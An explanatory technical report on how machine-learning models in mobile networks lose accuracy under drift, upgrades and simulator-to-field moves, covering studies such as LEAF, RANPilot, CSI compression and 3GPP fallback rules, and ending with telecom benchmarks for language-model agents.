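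NRMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²) / (highest value − lowest value).

In this study, an error below 0.1 counted as very good. A gradient-boosting model called CatBoost, trained once on data up to 1 July 2018, had an average error of 0.116 when forecasting data volume, and its error was below 0.1 on 473 days. Its error jumped in April 2020, when people under lockdown used their home broadband instead of the mobile network. The error returned to normal later that year, then rose gradually from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022.

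All four families followed this pattern, and so did models trained on one week to one year of data. Two weeks of data worked about as well as a year, so too little training data did not cause the later errors.

Forecasts of dropped calls became more accurate after April 2020. The error in forecasts of peak users rose sharply in the second half of 2019, but lost data caused the increase.

In their 2023 study, Liu and colleagues define concept drift broadly enough to include changes in the inputs alone, so some of what they measured was covariate shift. By early 2022, for example, some stations carried more traffic than any in the training data. A model needs new examples to handle such loads, but its old examples are still correct, whereas concept drift in the narrower sense would make them wrong.

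### Why retraining could make forecasts worse

Many operators retrain their models on a fixed schedule. Liu and colleagues tested this with CatBoost, using only the latest 14 days of data for each retraining. Compared with a model that was never retrained, weekly retraining cut the average error by 27 to 55% for four of the six indicators. But weekly retraining also raised the error for dropped calls by 48%, and retraining every 180 days raised the error for voice gaps by 76%.

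Retraining on new data can make forecasts worse because dropped calls and voice gaps come in bursts. If the latest two weeks include a burst, the new model forecasts as if that were normal, and if they don't, it learns nothing about bursts. Old conditions can also return, as they did after the lockdown, and a model trained before the change may then forecast better than one trained during it.

How much retraining can worsen forecasts is uncertain. In one of the study's tables, retraining every 90 days raised the error for voice gaps by 42%, but in another, apparently for the same set-up, it lowered the error by 3%. Monthly retraining also slightly raised the error for both bursty indicators on the 412 fixed stations, so the risk looks real, but the largest percentages deserve little weight.

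### How LEAF chooses what to relearn

LEAF, short for Local Error Approximation of Features, retrains only after an alarm and selects the data for each new model:

1. It monitors the model's daily errors and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent days with earlier ones. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, D = max |F_old(e) − F_new(e)|, where F(e) is the share of days with an error of at most e. If 90% of earlier days but only 40% of recent days had an error below 0.1, D is at least 0.5.
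2. It looks for the inputs behind the errors. It shuffles the values of one input at a time and ranks the inputs by how much worse the forecasts become. It then groups inputs that rise and fall together and picks the most important one from each group.
3. It sorts the records into bins by the value of a chosen input and calculates the error in each bin. This shows where the model is weak, for example only at very busy stations.
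4. It discards part of the old training set, draws replacements mainly from the bins with large errors, and trains a new model. For bursty indicators it weights bins by the cube of their error, so a bin with twice the error supplies eight times as many examples.

In early 2022, LEAF's detector raised an alarm about the forecasts of data volume. The most important input was past data volume, which represented a group of 32 related inputs. For stations with past volumes between 0.6 and 1.3 million megabytes, the error was more than ten times as high as on the training data. The worst 5% of errors came mostly from suburban stations. According to the researchers, people there had changed how they moved around after the winter break.

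The table shows how each method changed CatBoost's average error on the growing network, compared with never retraining. The numbers in brackets show how often each method retrained the model.

| Indicator | Every 7 days (169) | Every 30 days (39) | After each alarm (7 to 30) | LEAF, best version (8 to 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | −40% | −31% | −31% | −33% |
| Peak users | −55% | −44% | −51% | −52% |
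| Download speed | −27% | −21% | −22% | −23% |
| Successful connections | −48% | −40% | −44% | −48% |
| Dropped calls | +48% | −1% | −7% | −7% |
| Voice gaps | 0% | +3% | −13% | −12% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that LEAF "consistently outperforms" periodic retraining, but they compared it only with monthly and quarterly schedules. Weekly retraining was more accurate than LEAF for the first three indicators and equally accurate for the fourth. But LEAF needed far fewer retrains and avoided the large error on dropped calls. Simply retraining after each alarm did almost as well as LEAF in most rows. The "best version" results also slightly overstate LEAF's performance, because the researchers picked the number of input groups for each indicator after seeing the results.

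The researchers tried four models on six indicators at the 412 fixed stations, for a total of 24 combinations. The basic version of LEAF had the lowest error in 13 of them. It beat monthly retraining in all 12 combinations that used decision trees, but was never the best method for nearest-neighbour models. It reduced retraining most for dropped calls, with 77% fewer retrains than the monthly schedule, and the error there fell by less than 4%.

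A planner might also have to wait for the benefit of a new model. LEAF's error fell soon after each alarm, including the one at the start of the lockdown, but the researchers appear to have scored each new model on the days right after its training. Its first usable forecasts would have been for days six months later. For example, an operator had to make its 180-day forecast for May 2020 in November 2019, before the lockdown triggered a new model.

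### Changed customers or a broken counter

LEAF detects drift from forecast errors, which an operator can calculate only once the forecast day arrives. A detector that examines only the inputs can raise an alarm sooner. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) tested such a detector, ALERT, on Bluetooth signals from 25 nodes in a campus park. At one spot, signal strength ranged from −102 to −78 dBm in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring, when leaves weakened the signals.

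ALERT trains a small neural network on the old data and compares how the network represents old and new data. Besides the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it uses the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of old and new values in range i. Suppose a cell used to have low load in 50% of hours, medium load in 30% and high load in 20%, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.24, well above 0.1, the level below which analysts usually see no significant change.

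ALERT had an F1 score of 0.90 on the park data and 0.88 on a set of radio links with artificial faults, higher than ten standard detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real changes caught. Both datasets came from testbeds, so these results are weak evidence of how ALERT would perform in an operator's network, where many things change at once.

A change in the inputs also doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, report that the two are only weakly related in practice. They simulated two causes of a fall in recorded activity at a music-streaming service: customers becoming less active, and a software fault that recorded active customers as inactive. One method of estimating the model's F1 score assumes that the customers have changed. On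 average, it was off by 0.01 when this was true and by 0.16 when the software was at fault. Another method, which assumes a recording fault, was off by 0.05 when this was true and by 0.41 when the customers had changed.

Operators have the same problem with traffic counters, which can overflow or report late while customers notice nothing. *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (du Toit, Fita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the operator Vodacom, that is designed to distinguish such faults from real failures. Every 15 minutes, one model predicts a region's traffic from the time and date. A second model uses the difference between predicted and actual traffic, and the number of pieces of equipment and network access points that reported data, to classify the network as failed or working.

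The models use online learning, which means they update as data arrive. The first model predicts each outcome before training on it, so the test never uses future data. The second model learns from confirmed failures, and confirmation may come late because engineers have to investigate each failure.

The published precision and recall are averages over failures and normal operation, which makes failure detection look better or worse than it is. The published false-alarm rates make it possible to calculate approximate figures for failures alone:

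| Method | Failure intervals caught | Alarms that were real | Normal intervals flagged per region per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic threshold | 1% | Under 1% | 19 |
| One linear model | 23% | 86% | 0.04 |
| Two linear stages | 65% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Two stages with a neural network | 96% | 27% | 2.6 |

The two-stage design clearly helped the linear model, though it still missed about a third of the failure intervals. The fixed threshold was a very weak baseline, flagging a fifth of all normal intervals and almost no failures. An operator that adjusts its thresholds carefully would probably do better. Online learning also has a risk, because a model that keeps updating can come to treat slow deterioration as normal.

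### How a random split flatters a forecast

In a random split, developers pick the test hours at random, so most of those hours have neighbours in the training set. If 80% of the hours go into training, a test hour has at least one adjacent training hour 96% of the time and one on each side 64% of the time. A flexible model that receives the date and hour as inputs can estimate a test hour's traffic from the hours on either side, but in use the next hour's traffic is never available.

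The benefit can be large. Take the part of a cell's load that the usual daily pattern does not explain, and suppose its correlation from one hour to the next is ρ = 0.9, fading at the same rate over longer gaps. If a model knows the hours on both sides, its typical error, as a fraction of the load's normal variation, can be as low as

√((1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)) = 0.32.

For a real forecast made 24 hours ahead, the best possible figure is

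√(1 − ρ⁴⁸) = 0.997.

The random split makes the error look about a third of its true size, because the model is filling gaps in known data, which is much easier than forecasting.

A split by time corrects this. Developers might train on January to September and test on November and December, leaving a gap so that no training example's answer falls in the test period. For a 180-day forecast, the gap has to cover 180 days. They should also repeat the test from several starting dates, because LEAF's static model would have looked good in a test that ended in early 2020, just before its error jumped.

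If the model will also serve new base stations, the test needs stations that are absent from training. Otherwise the model can do well on the test by learning each station's own traffic patterns, which don't help at a new site. Neighbouring stations share much of their traffic, so holding out whole districts is safer than holding out scattered stations.

Answers can leak into a model's inputs even when its test data come from a later period than its training data. *Structured Error Analysis*, by Priyank Jain, a data scientist at the US operator Boost Mobile, gives the example of a diagnostic code that engineers enter only after confirming a fault. A model trained with this code appears to predict faults very well, but the code is still blank when the operator needs the prediction. Jain advises investigating an unexpectedly excellent score as a possible bug.

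### What 72 studies tested

Few published studies state that they split their data by time or place. *From Data to Deployment* (Kabeer, Nordin and Lau, 2026) reviewed 72 journal articles published between January 2022 and June 2026 on using data to optimise mobile networks.

| What the study did | Studies out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Analysed recorded data offline only | 45 |
| Tested on a separate site, dataset or platform | 6 |
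| Stated a split by time or place | 4 |
| Measured a network KPI after taking an action | 4 |
| Reported the uncertainty of its results or predictions | 3 |

LEAF is one of the four studies with a stated split by time or place. None of the 14 traffic forecasting studies is among them. Ten of those 14 used the same public records from Milan and the Italian province of Trentino, collected in 2013 and 2014, so good results on those records don't show that a model suits a current network.

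The remaining 27 of the 72 studies used replayed data, simulation or physical experiments. None reached the review's highest level, which is sustained automatic control of a production network with monitoring and a way to undo changes.

These counts are minimums. Kabeer and colleagues counted a practice only when an article stated it explicitly, so some studies may have split their data by time without mentioning it. One person did most of the screening and classification, and the review excluded conference papers and industry reports, where operators may describe more live tests. It also did not measure how much random splits inflated the scores. But even if five times as many studies had used a proper split, they would still make up less than a third of the studies reviewed.

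### Errors that an average hides

A high overall test score can hide the places where a model often fails. Jain gives an invented example of a fault detector that is right 94% of the time nationally, 97% at dense urban sites and 61% at rural ones. For these figures to be consistent, rural sites must supply about 8% of the cases but more than half of the errors. An operator that looked only at the national score would overestimate the detector's accuracy at rural sites.

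An average can also hide large errors in the busiest hours. For example, a forecast that is 3% off for 21 hours of the day and 25% too low for the three busiest has an average error of under 6%.

Jain recommends keeping the inputs, prediction and outcome of every test case, then calculating the error separately for each kind of site, equipment and traffic. Developers then look for patterns in the largest errors and decide whether to fix each weakness, accept it or stop using the model where it occurs. LEAF's bins automate part of this search, which can find weaknesses like the one at the suburban stations.

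However, scores for small groups can be misleading. Suppose a detector is 94% accurate on every kind of case, and its developers divide the test into 40 groups of 50 cases. The worst group will probably score about 86% by chance alone. Developers should therefore check a low-scoring group on new data before they change the model.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A forecast that is too high can lead an operator to buy equipment it doesn't need, and one that is too low leaves customers with slow service. The static LEAF model overestimated traffic at busy stations from March to November 2020 and again from October 2021, so an operator that relied on it might have built more capacity than it needed. The model also underestimated demand at other busy stations. NRMSE gives both kinds of error the same weight, although they usually do different amounts of harm.

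If each unit of missing capacity costs u and each unused unit costs o, the cheapest plan is to build enough to meet demand with probability

u / (u + o).

If a shortage costs four times as much as spare capacity, the operator should build enough capacity to have an 80% chance of covering demand. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 gigabytes a day and its errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the errors is 100 gigabytes, the operator should build for about 1,084 gigabytes a day. If it is 200, the operator should build for about 1,168. The operator therefore needs to know how uncertain the forecast is to choose the right capacity.

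Energy saving needs the same information. Suppose switching off a cell for an hour saves $0.20 but costs $20 in lost service if the neighbouring cells become overloaded. Switching it off pays only if the chance of overload is below 1%, and a forecast of "30% load" does not give that chance. In *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue for forecasts that include their uncertainty, so that the network can act more cautiously when confidence is low. Kabeer and colleagues add that energy savings in a simulation do not show that a real network could cope with gaps in coverage or delays in switching cells back on.

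In *TUBO*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting system that uses uncertainty in this way. The system runs each model in a pool several times with random parts switched off, and measures the model's uncertainty by how much its forecasts vary. It then uses the forecast from the least uncertain model. A separate model predicts sudden bursts of traffic. When it predicts one, the system uses current measurements instead of the forecast.

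Yuan and colleagues report forecasts four times as accurate as earlier methods on records from three backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities or countries. When they used the forecasts to route traffic, the network carried three times as much traffic as it did with the best earlier forecasts. They also predicted bursts with up to 94% accuracy, but bursts made up only about 1 to 2% of the data. If accuracy here means the share of all predictions that were correct, a model that never predicted a burst would score about 98%. Mobile cells may also behave differently from backbone links, which combine the traffic of far more people.

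An operator has to test a model's uncertainty estimates as well as its forecasts. Kabeer and colleagues describe a model that filled in missing KPIs with errors mostly below 5%, but its uncertainty estimates had little relation to its actual errors. An operator can check for this by counting how often later measurements fall inside the model's 90% range. If only 60% do, measurements are falling outside the range four times as often as the operator expects. The count has to continue after release, because a range based on last year's errors can become too narrow when customers change their habits or an upgrade changes the network overnight.

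## Radio-network models after an upgrade and outside their simulator

The forecasting models at the US operator lost accuracy over months, but an upgrade can make a model's training data out of date within seconds. Yu, Shen and colleagues (*RANPILOT*, 2026) measured this on a 5G testbed by adding cells and changing control rules. The change can be just as abrupt when a model is used outside the simulator it was trained in. Developers first train many radio-link models in simulators because measuring real radio channels is slow and expensive.

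### Open RAN and its control applications

A traditional base station is a single closed system. Open RAN splits the station into separate parts with published interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from different suppliers. A radio unit sends and receives signals, a distributed unit schedules the phones' transmissions, and a central unit handles tasks such as handovers between cells.

Another component, the RAN Intelligent Controller, collects measurements from these units and runs small control applications called xApps. An xApp can contain a learned model, such as one that chooses which cell should serve a phone. Operators can add a radio unit or replace an xApp fairly easily, but each change can alter the measurements that the other models depend on.

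The testbed had two software-defined radios, commercial OnePlus and Xiaomi phones, and one workstation that ran the base-station and core-network software. The researchers collected more than 30 million measurement points, each with over 60 metrics.

### What one new cell did to two models

The first model forecast a phone's average throughput for the next two seconds so that a video app could choose a picture quality the connection could sustain. After the researchers added a cell, the forecasts lagged behind the actual throughput and the video often stalled, especially when the phone was moving. Most of the failures coincided with updates to the radio control policies, which covered events such as handovers to or from the new cell that were absent from the training data. Recent throughput that used to precede steady service could now precede a sudden drop, which is a form of concept drift.

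The second model was an anomaly detector, which learns what normal measurements look like and raises an alarm when new ones differ. It failed in opposite ways after two changes:

- When two radio units shared one distributed unit, their traffic collided on the link between them. The old detector caught none of these anomalies. Its accuracy was 30%, and all of its correct answers were normal samples that it had left alone.
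- When the two radio units ran as separate cells, their signals overlapped. The old detector often mistook this harmless interference for an illegal transmitter. It caught 86.5% of the real anomalies, but fewer than half of its alarms were real, and its accuracy was 50%.

The published figures for the second case imply that about 44% of the test samples were anomalies and that the old detector flagged almost four in five of the normal samples.

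### Why the average similarity hid the problem

Yu and colleagues measured how far the new traffic was from the training data. They recorded 20 minutes before and 20 minutes after the change, cut the recordings into two-second intervals, and treated each interval's measurements as a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two such lists is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions. For each interval x, the researchers kept only its similarity to the closest training sample t:

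s(x) = max over t of cos(x, t).

The overall similarity stayed about the same after the change. But s was below 0.7 for 8% of the new traffic, and on this traffic the throughput forecast was off by more than 10 megabits per second. The exact percentage is uncertain because it is based on only about 48 of the 600 intervals in the twenty minutes, or a minute and a half of traffic.

An average can hide a change of this size. Suppose every interval scores 0.95 before the upgrade, and afterwards 92% still do while 8% score 0.6. The average falls only from 0.95 to 0.92. An operator would notice the problem much sooner by counting the intervals below 0.7.

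Cosine similarity also misses some changes. Doubling every number in a sample leaves the score unchanged, so a cell with twice the load on every metric would look familiar.

The researchers measured recovery by "AI downtime", the time from the change until a model reaches 95% of the best performance it can achieve on the new network. The network and the model keep running during this period, but the model's output is poor. With continued training on live data, the throughput model took 29 minutes to recover and the anomaly detector took 20. Training new models from scratch took 31 and 21 minutes, so starting from the old models saved only one or two minutes.

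Collecting data took 25 of the 29 minutes. If unfamiliar traffic makes up 8% of the total, a 25-minute recording contains only two minutes of it.

Half an hour of poor forecasts after each weekly upgrade would be only 0.3% of the week, but that is when an operator most needs a working anomaly detector, because the outages at Rogers, AT&T, Optus and Telstra all followed changes by staff or contractors. An operator that makes the same change at a thousand sites in one night could also lose a thousand detectors at once.

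### Preparing the model before the change

RANPilot, the system that Yu and colleagues built, uses the fact that operators plan their upgrades. It works in four steps:

1. **Emulate the planned change.** Starting from a 10-minute recording of the current network, RANPilot builds a simplified software copy and applies the change to it. It replays the recorded traffic for unchanged units and adjusts it for new ones.
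2. **Generate more data.** The copy produces 10 minutes of artificial measurements. A small neural network, trained on data from this and earlier changes, extends them to an hour.
3. **Adapt the model** on these data before the upgrade.
4. **Finish on live data** after the upgrade, giving priority to the traffic that differs most from the usual pattern.

The copy does not trace every radio wave. It estimates signal quality from the transmit power minus the loss over distance, with random terms for obstacles and fading, and then subtracts the noise. For packets that collide when several radio units share a link, it uses

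P_loss = 1 − e^(−2S/C),

where S is the traffic on the link and C its capacity. At half capacity this gives a 63% chance of loss, which seems very high for a working link. The researchers fitted the factor 2 to their own measurements, so an operator with other equipment would need to measure it again.

| Model | Change | AI downtime, live data only | AI downtime, RANPilot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
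| Throughput forecast | New cell | 29 min | 1.7 min | 94% |
| Resource allocation | New cell | 26 min | 4 min | 85% |
| Resource allocation | New goal, avoiding video stalls | 21 min | 3 min | 86% |
| Anomaly detection | Two radio units share a distributed unit | 19.6 min | 1.3 min | 93% |
| Anomaly detection | Two separate cells | 23.7 min | 2.4 min | 90% |

Yu and colleagues summarise the reduction as 85 to 94%, although they also report 95% for the throughput model after a change in handover policy. Most of the benefit came from emulating the change. For the throughput model with the new cell, the emulated data alone cut the time spent collecting live data from 25 minutes to 7.9. Adding the extra generated data reduced it to 2 minutes, and selecting the live data reduced it to 0.9. Adding random noise to the old recordings instead was almost as bad as not updating the model.

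Right after the upgrade, the prepared anomaly detectors were 89.1% and 97.5% accurate. These scores would be less informative in a real network, where anomalies are rarer than in the test. With two separate cells, the prepared detector flagged about 4% of normal samples, and 95% of its alarms were real. If only 1% of samples were anomalies, it would still catch nearly all of them, but only about one alarm in five would be real.

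Generating the extra data took about 15 minutes before each upgrade, which matters little if the operator knows the date days in advance.

RANPilot cannot prepare a model for a sudden crowd, a new source of interference or a withdrawn frequency licence, because nobody can enter these events in the plan. It also assumes that users and surroundings stay much the same. When the researchers moved the network to a site it had not served before, the artificial data resembled the real traffic much less. The software copy represents antenna changes only as differences in signal strength, so it cannot represent beamforming, which 5G networks use to aim signals at individual phones.

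All the evidence comes from one small testbed, and the researchers compared RANPilot only with other ways of adapting a model. An operator could instead switch the model off before the upgrade and use a conventional rule until retraining is complete. For a video-quality forecast, half an hour with a simpler rule might be acceptable.

### Trained in one simulator, tested in another

Beamforming needs detailed knowledge of the radio channel, meaning how walls, vehicles and distance alter a signal on its way to the phone. The phone measures the channel and sends back a report called channel state information (CSI), which can be large. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (Korpi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype by Nokia and Qualcomm in which one phone's uncompressed report was 71,680 bits every 10 milliseconds, or about 7 megabits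 per second. A learned encoder on the phone compressed the report 28-fold, and a learned decoder at the base station restored it.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, tested how well such models work outside the conditions of their training. The study examines what stands in the way of using learned models after Release 19, the 2025 edition of the 3GPP standards. The researchers generated channels for four settings with two simulators:

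- DeepMIMO follows individual radio paths through a fixed three-dimensional scene. They used it for an outdoor street crossing and an indoor conference room.
- QuaDRiGa draws the paths at random from statistics for a type of place. They used it for a factory hall and for a highway with cars at 140 km/h.

They trained five model designs in each setting, with 50,000 or more examples, and tested every model in all four. The models compressed the channel data to a quarter of its size. The error measure compares the restored channel Ĥ with the true channel H:

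NMSE = average of |H − Ĥ|² / |H|².

Engineers usually give this error in decibels, where −10 dB is an error of 10%, −20 dB is 1% and −30 dB is 0.1%. The table shows the results for StarCANet, the design with the lowest error in most tests, as percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on conference room | Tested on street | Tested on factory | Tested on highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room (DeepMIMO) | 0.03% | 13% | 27% | 11% |
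| Street (DeepMIMO) | 8% | 0.03% | 28% | 11% |
| Factory (QuaDRiGa) | 0.2% | 12% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Highway (QuaDRiGa) | 9% | 12% | 10% | 0.04% |

A model that was almost perfect in its own setting usually had an error of around 10% or more in other settings, often several hundred times its error in the original one. Tests on new samples from the same setting would suggest a much smaller gap, and Gao and colleagues note that most studies run only such tests. 3GPP's guidance also describes three harder tests: testing on a different dataset, testing on that dataset after further training on it, and training on a mixture of both datasets.

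The researchers conclude that errors grow most when a model moves between simulators, but their numbers only partly support this. The conference-room model did about as badly on the street, in the same simulator, as on the highway in the other simulator. The factory model had an error of only 0.2% in the conference room. To isolate the simulator's effect, the researchers would have to build the same place in both simulators.

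The factory model did even better on the highway than the highway model. The many metal surfaces in a factory hall scatter signals, so a highway may be easier for a model trained in the factory. But the highway model had an error of 10% in the factory.

The highway results for the models trained in the conference room match those for the models trained on the street to the first decimal place, for all five designs, both before and after further training. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests a copying error in the published table.

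Further training in the new setting, known as fine-tuning, recovered most of the lost performance. After fine-tuning on the street, the conference-room version of StarCANet had an error of 0.03%, as low as that of the model trained there from the start. But the researchers used the full set of training examples from the new setting and as many training rounds as for a new model, so this does not show that adapting a model takes less data or training than starting over.

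The results also don't support the paper's conclusion that starting from an existing model is generally better. When StarCANet started from a model trained on the factory or the highway, fine-tuning left a higher error than training from scratch in all six cases. On the highway, fine-tuning raised the factory model's error from 0.01% to 0.17%.

### Tests with measured channels and real phones

Simulated channels usually leave out the flaws of real radios, such as small timing errors and antennas of unequal strength. In *Sim2Field*, Ford, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much these flaws affect a model that estimates the channel at the base station. Leaving timing errors out of the training data raised the model's error by up to 0.79 dB, or about 20%, and leaving out the antenna differences raised it by up to 0.65 dB. These effects are small compared with the several-hundredfold increases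 between settings in Gao's study. But the test data were also simulated, so flaws the researchers did not think of are missing from both the training and test data.

Several studies have tested simulator-trained models on measured channels. *Generalizable Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback in Unseen Environments* (2025) used measurements from nine areas of a campus and allowed no fine-tuning. Its own model had less than a fifth of the error of a standard design, so the choice of model can narrow the gap considerably. *Great X* (2025) reports an error of about 3% after fine-tuning on a limited number of measured samples. *A Wireless World Model for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) fine-tuned a model on data from a 6G prototype, with about 13% as many measured samples as simulated ones. The model predicted the channel on neighbouring frequencies better than two earlier models. The two fine-tuning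 results are better evidence than Gao's that fine-tuning can work with less new data. But all three tests used recorded channels, so they did not show what happens when a network acts on the model's output.

Live tests have been small. Ford and colleagues, mainly at Samsung, tested their channel estimator in an indoor laboratory with a commercial phone and measured throughput gains of up to 40%. They still describe AI-based wireless systems as largely untested in the field.

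In the Nokia and Qualcomm trial, a prototype phone and base station exchanged compressed CSI over the air. The companies trained their models separately and shared only example data, because neither wanted to reveal its design. Korpi and colleagues report higher throughput than with a conventional method, but some of the gain may come from finer beam adjustment. The conventional method used one beam setting for the whole frequency band, while the learned reports allowed different settings for different parts of it. Models trained on both indoor and outdoor measurements did best, which fits the simulator results.

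### Monitoring, switching and fallback in the standard

A model can fail in a new place, so the network needs a way to detect the failure and stop using the model. On the radio link, Release 19 supports learned models for choosing beams, predicting how the channel will change, and locating phones. A model for choosing beams can run at the base station or on the phone, but 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* allows channel prediction only on the phone.

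The base station checks its own models and does not report its decisions about them to the phone. It also starts the checks and makes the decisions for a model on the phone, using measurements or scores that the phone sends. It can keep the model, switch to another, or fall back to the conventional non-AI method.

Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, describe the scores. For beams, the score counts how often one of the best measured beams was among the model's top predictions. For CSI, it compares the predicted beam setting w̃ with the correct one w:

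SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²).

The score is 1 if the two settings aim the signal in exactly the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, the base station has to send extra reference signals that reveal the true channel. Sending them more often reduces the benefit of the model, because one of the reasons for using it is to avoid such signals.

A falling score doesn't always mean that the model is wrong, because a weaker signal makes the channel harder for any model to predict. A wrong model whose score rises is more troublesome, and Huang and colleagues demonstrated this case in a simulation. They moved a compression model from small street-level cells to large cells with higher antennas. The score can rise after this move even if the wrong model stays in use, because the channels in large cells are simpler. Switching to a model trained for the large cells improved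 the score by about 10%. If the score were 0.80 before the move, 0.82 with the wrong model and 0.90 with the right one, an alarm set at 0.75 would not go off.

Huang and colleagues therefore want networks to monitor the models' inputs as well as their outputs, by comparing the inputs with the training data. So far, 3GPP has concentrated on the outputs.

3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) also set out how a phone reports whether its model suits current conditions. The base station can send a code, called an associated ID, that represents conditions on the network's side. The phone compares the code with the information it has about its own models and reports which functions it can use. If conditions change and an active model no longer applies, the phone informs the base station but does not switch the model off. The base station "should" then switch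 it off, and in 3GPP documents "should" marks a recommendation.

Vendors and operators still have to decide much of what determines whether this works. If the base station sends no associated ID, the phone's maker decides how the phone checks whether a model applies. According to Gao and colleagues, 3GPP supplies no standard dataset or recommended baseline model. Huang and colleagues list other open problems, including how to choose between switching, adjusting and fallback, and how to keep the network from repeatedly switching between two models.

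The standard also sets no time limit for a correction. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated the effect of delay when a network activates a new control model just as conditions change. He tested 150 such models and added up how far service fell short of its target. With no correction, the average shortfall was 47.0. Returning to the old model when performance fell below a threshold cut it to 20.5 without delay, but only to 46.3 with a delay of five control steps. Blending the old and new models and shifting weight back to the old one at signs of instability cut the shortfall to 7.6 without delay, 35.0 with a delay of five steps and 44.4 with a delay of 40.

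Kumar used a very simple model of one cell, and the model's steps have no set length in milliseconds, so the results cannot show how fast a real network must react. They suggest, however, that a fallback can be useless if it arrives late, even when the monitoring works perfectly.

Compressed CSI makes timing harder still, because the phone's encoder and the base station's decoder have to match. 3GPP is working on rules for such pairs in Release 20, which it expects to continue through 2027. If one side switches models before the other, the decoder may not restore messages correctly. Kumar proposes that both sides switch together or enter an agreed recovery state, and that each keep a conventional method it can start on its own if it loses contact with the other.

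## AI agents in network operations: test scores and live networks

When a network fails, staff in the operations centre find the cause and repair the fault, and operators now give part of this work to language models. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. An agent is a program that lets such a model use tools, for example to run a command on a router and read the output. Some models score above 90% on telecom question sets, but agents do much worse when they have to choose what to examine, and most tests end before the repair.

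### What an agent does, and what it may change

A single incident can set off hundreds of alerts. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that large providers handle more than 200 incidents a week by hand. An agent starts from a ticket that describes the symptoms, such as slow traffic for one customer. It picks a likely cause, runs a command to test it, and uses the output to choose the next command, until it can name the faulty device and the cause.

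In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) propose an agent that also looks up standards and equipment manuals, writes a repair script, moves traffic away from the faulty equipment and opens a ticket for the field engineers.

In 2026, operators mostly did not let AI agents act on their own. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. Letting them carry out decisions without a person is a longer-term ambition. Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of telecom companies' generative AI deployments involve the network.

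TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from Level 0, where staff do everything by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs itself in every situation. At Level 3, the system handles certain tasks alone under set conditions. At Level 4, it works across several parts of the network and can act before customers notice a fault. Verizon has set Level 4 as a goal.

Some narrower software already works without manual intervention, including a Verizon application that handles some handovers for home-broadband customers. Verizon planned to install the controller for such applications across its whole network in 2026, and to test other applications that detect anomalies and explain their causes.

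### A test with eight possible answers

The GSMA, the association of mobile operators, runs Open-Telco, a set of tests for language models, and described the second version in October 2025 (GSMA, 2025). *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* (Powell) lists its five parts: multiple-choice questions, sorting standards documents, calculations, fault diagnosis, and turning plain-language requests into configurations. The best models scored under 30 on the configuration part, which tests the skill an agent needs to repair a network.

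Sana, Piovesan and colleagues created the fault-diagnosis part, TeleLogs, by simulating a phone in a car driving past 5G base stations (*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, 2025). Each question includes the phone's measurements, the settings of nearby antennas and eight possible reasons why the data rate fell below 600 megabits per second.

In the published example, the data rate falls from 600 to 0.14 megabits per second while the phone uses cell 919. It recovers to 347 after the phone switches to cell 737, and later exceeds 1,000. The model has to rule out the other causes. The car was slower than 40 km/h, the base station was less than 100 metres away, and the phone changed cells only once. The correct choice is "a neighboring cell provides higher throughput". The model gets full marks if it gives the number of the correct choice and none otherwise,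 whatever its explanation.

An engineer could not tell from that answer what to repair. The paper's list of causes instead includes "misconfigured handover thresholds", which are settings the engineer can change.

| Date | Model | TeleLogs accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3 32B, a general reasoning model | 34% |
| July 2025 | Qwen2.5 32B, after training on TeleLogs | 96% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 75% |
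| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53% |

The 2026 scores come from the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* and are based on 100 questions each, so a 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from about 66% to 84%. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user named htkong pointed out that a second Open Telco leaderboard gave the same model quite different scores. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

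Training a model on the same kind of question greatly improves its score. AT&T said that its fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 on TeleLogs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner Gen AI nearing trough of disillusionment*. But some of the gain can come from the layout of the test. When Sana and colleagues shuffled the numbering of the causes and the order of the tables, the score of their smallest trained model fell from 88% to 76%. The largest lost only about three points, so it relied much less on the layout.

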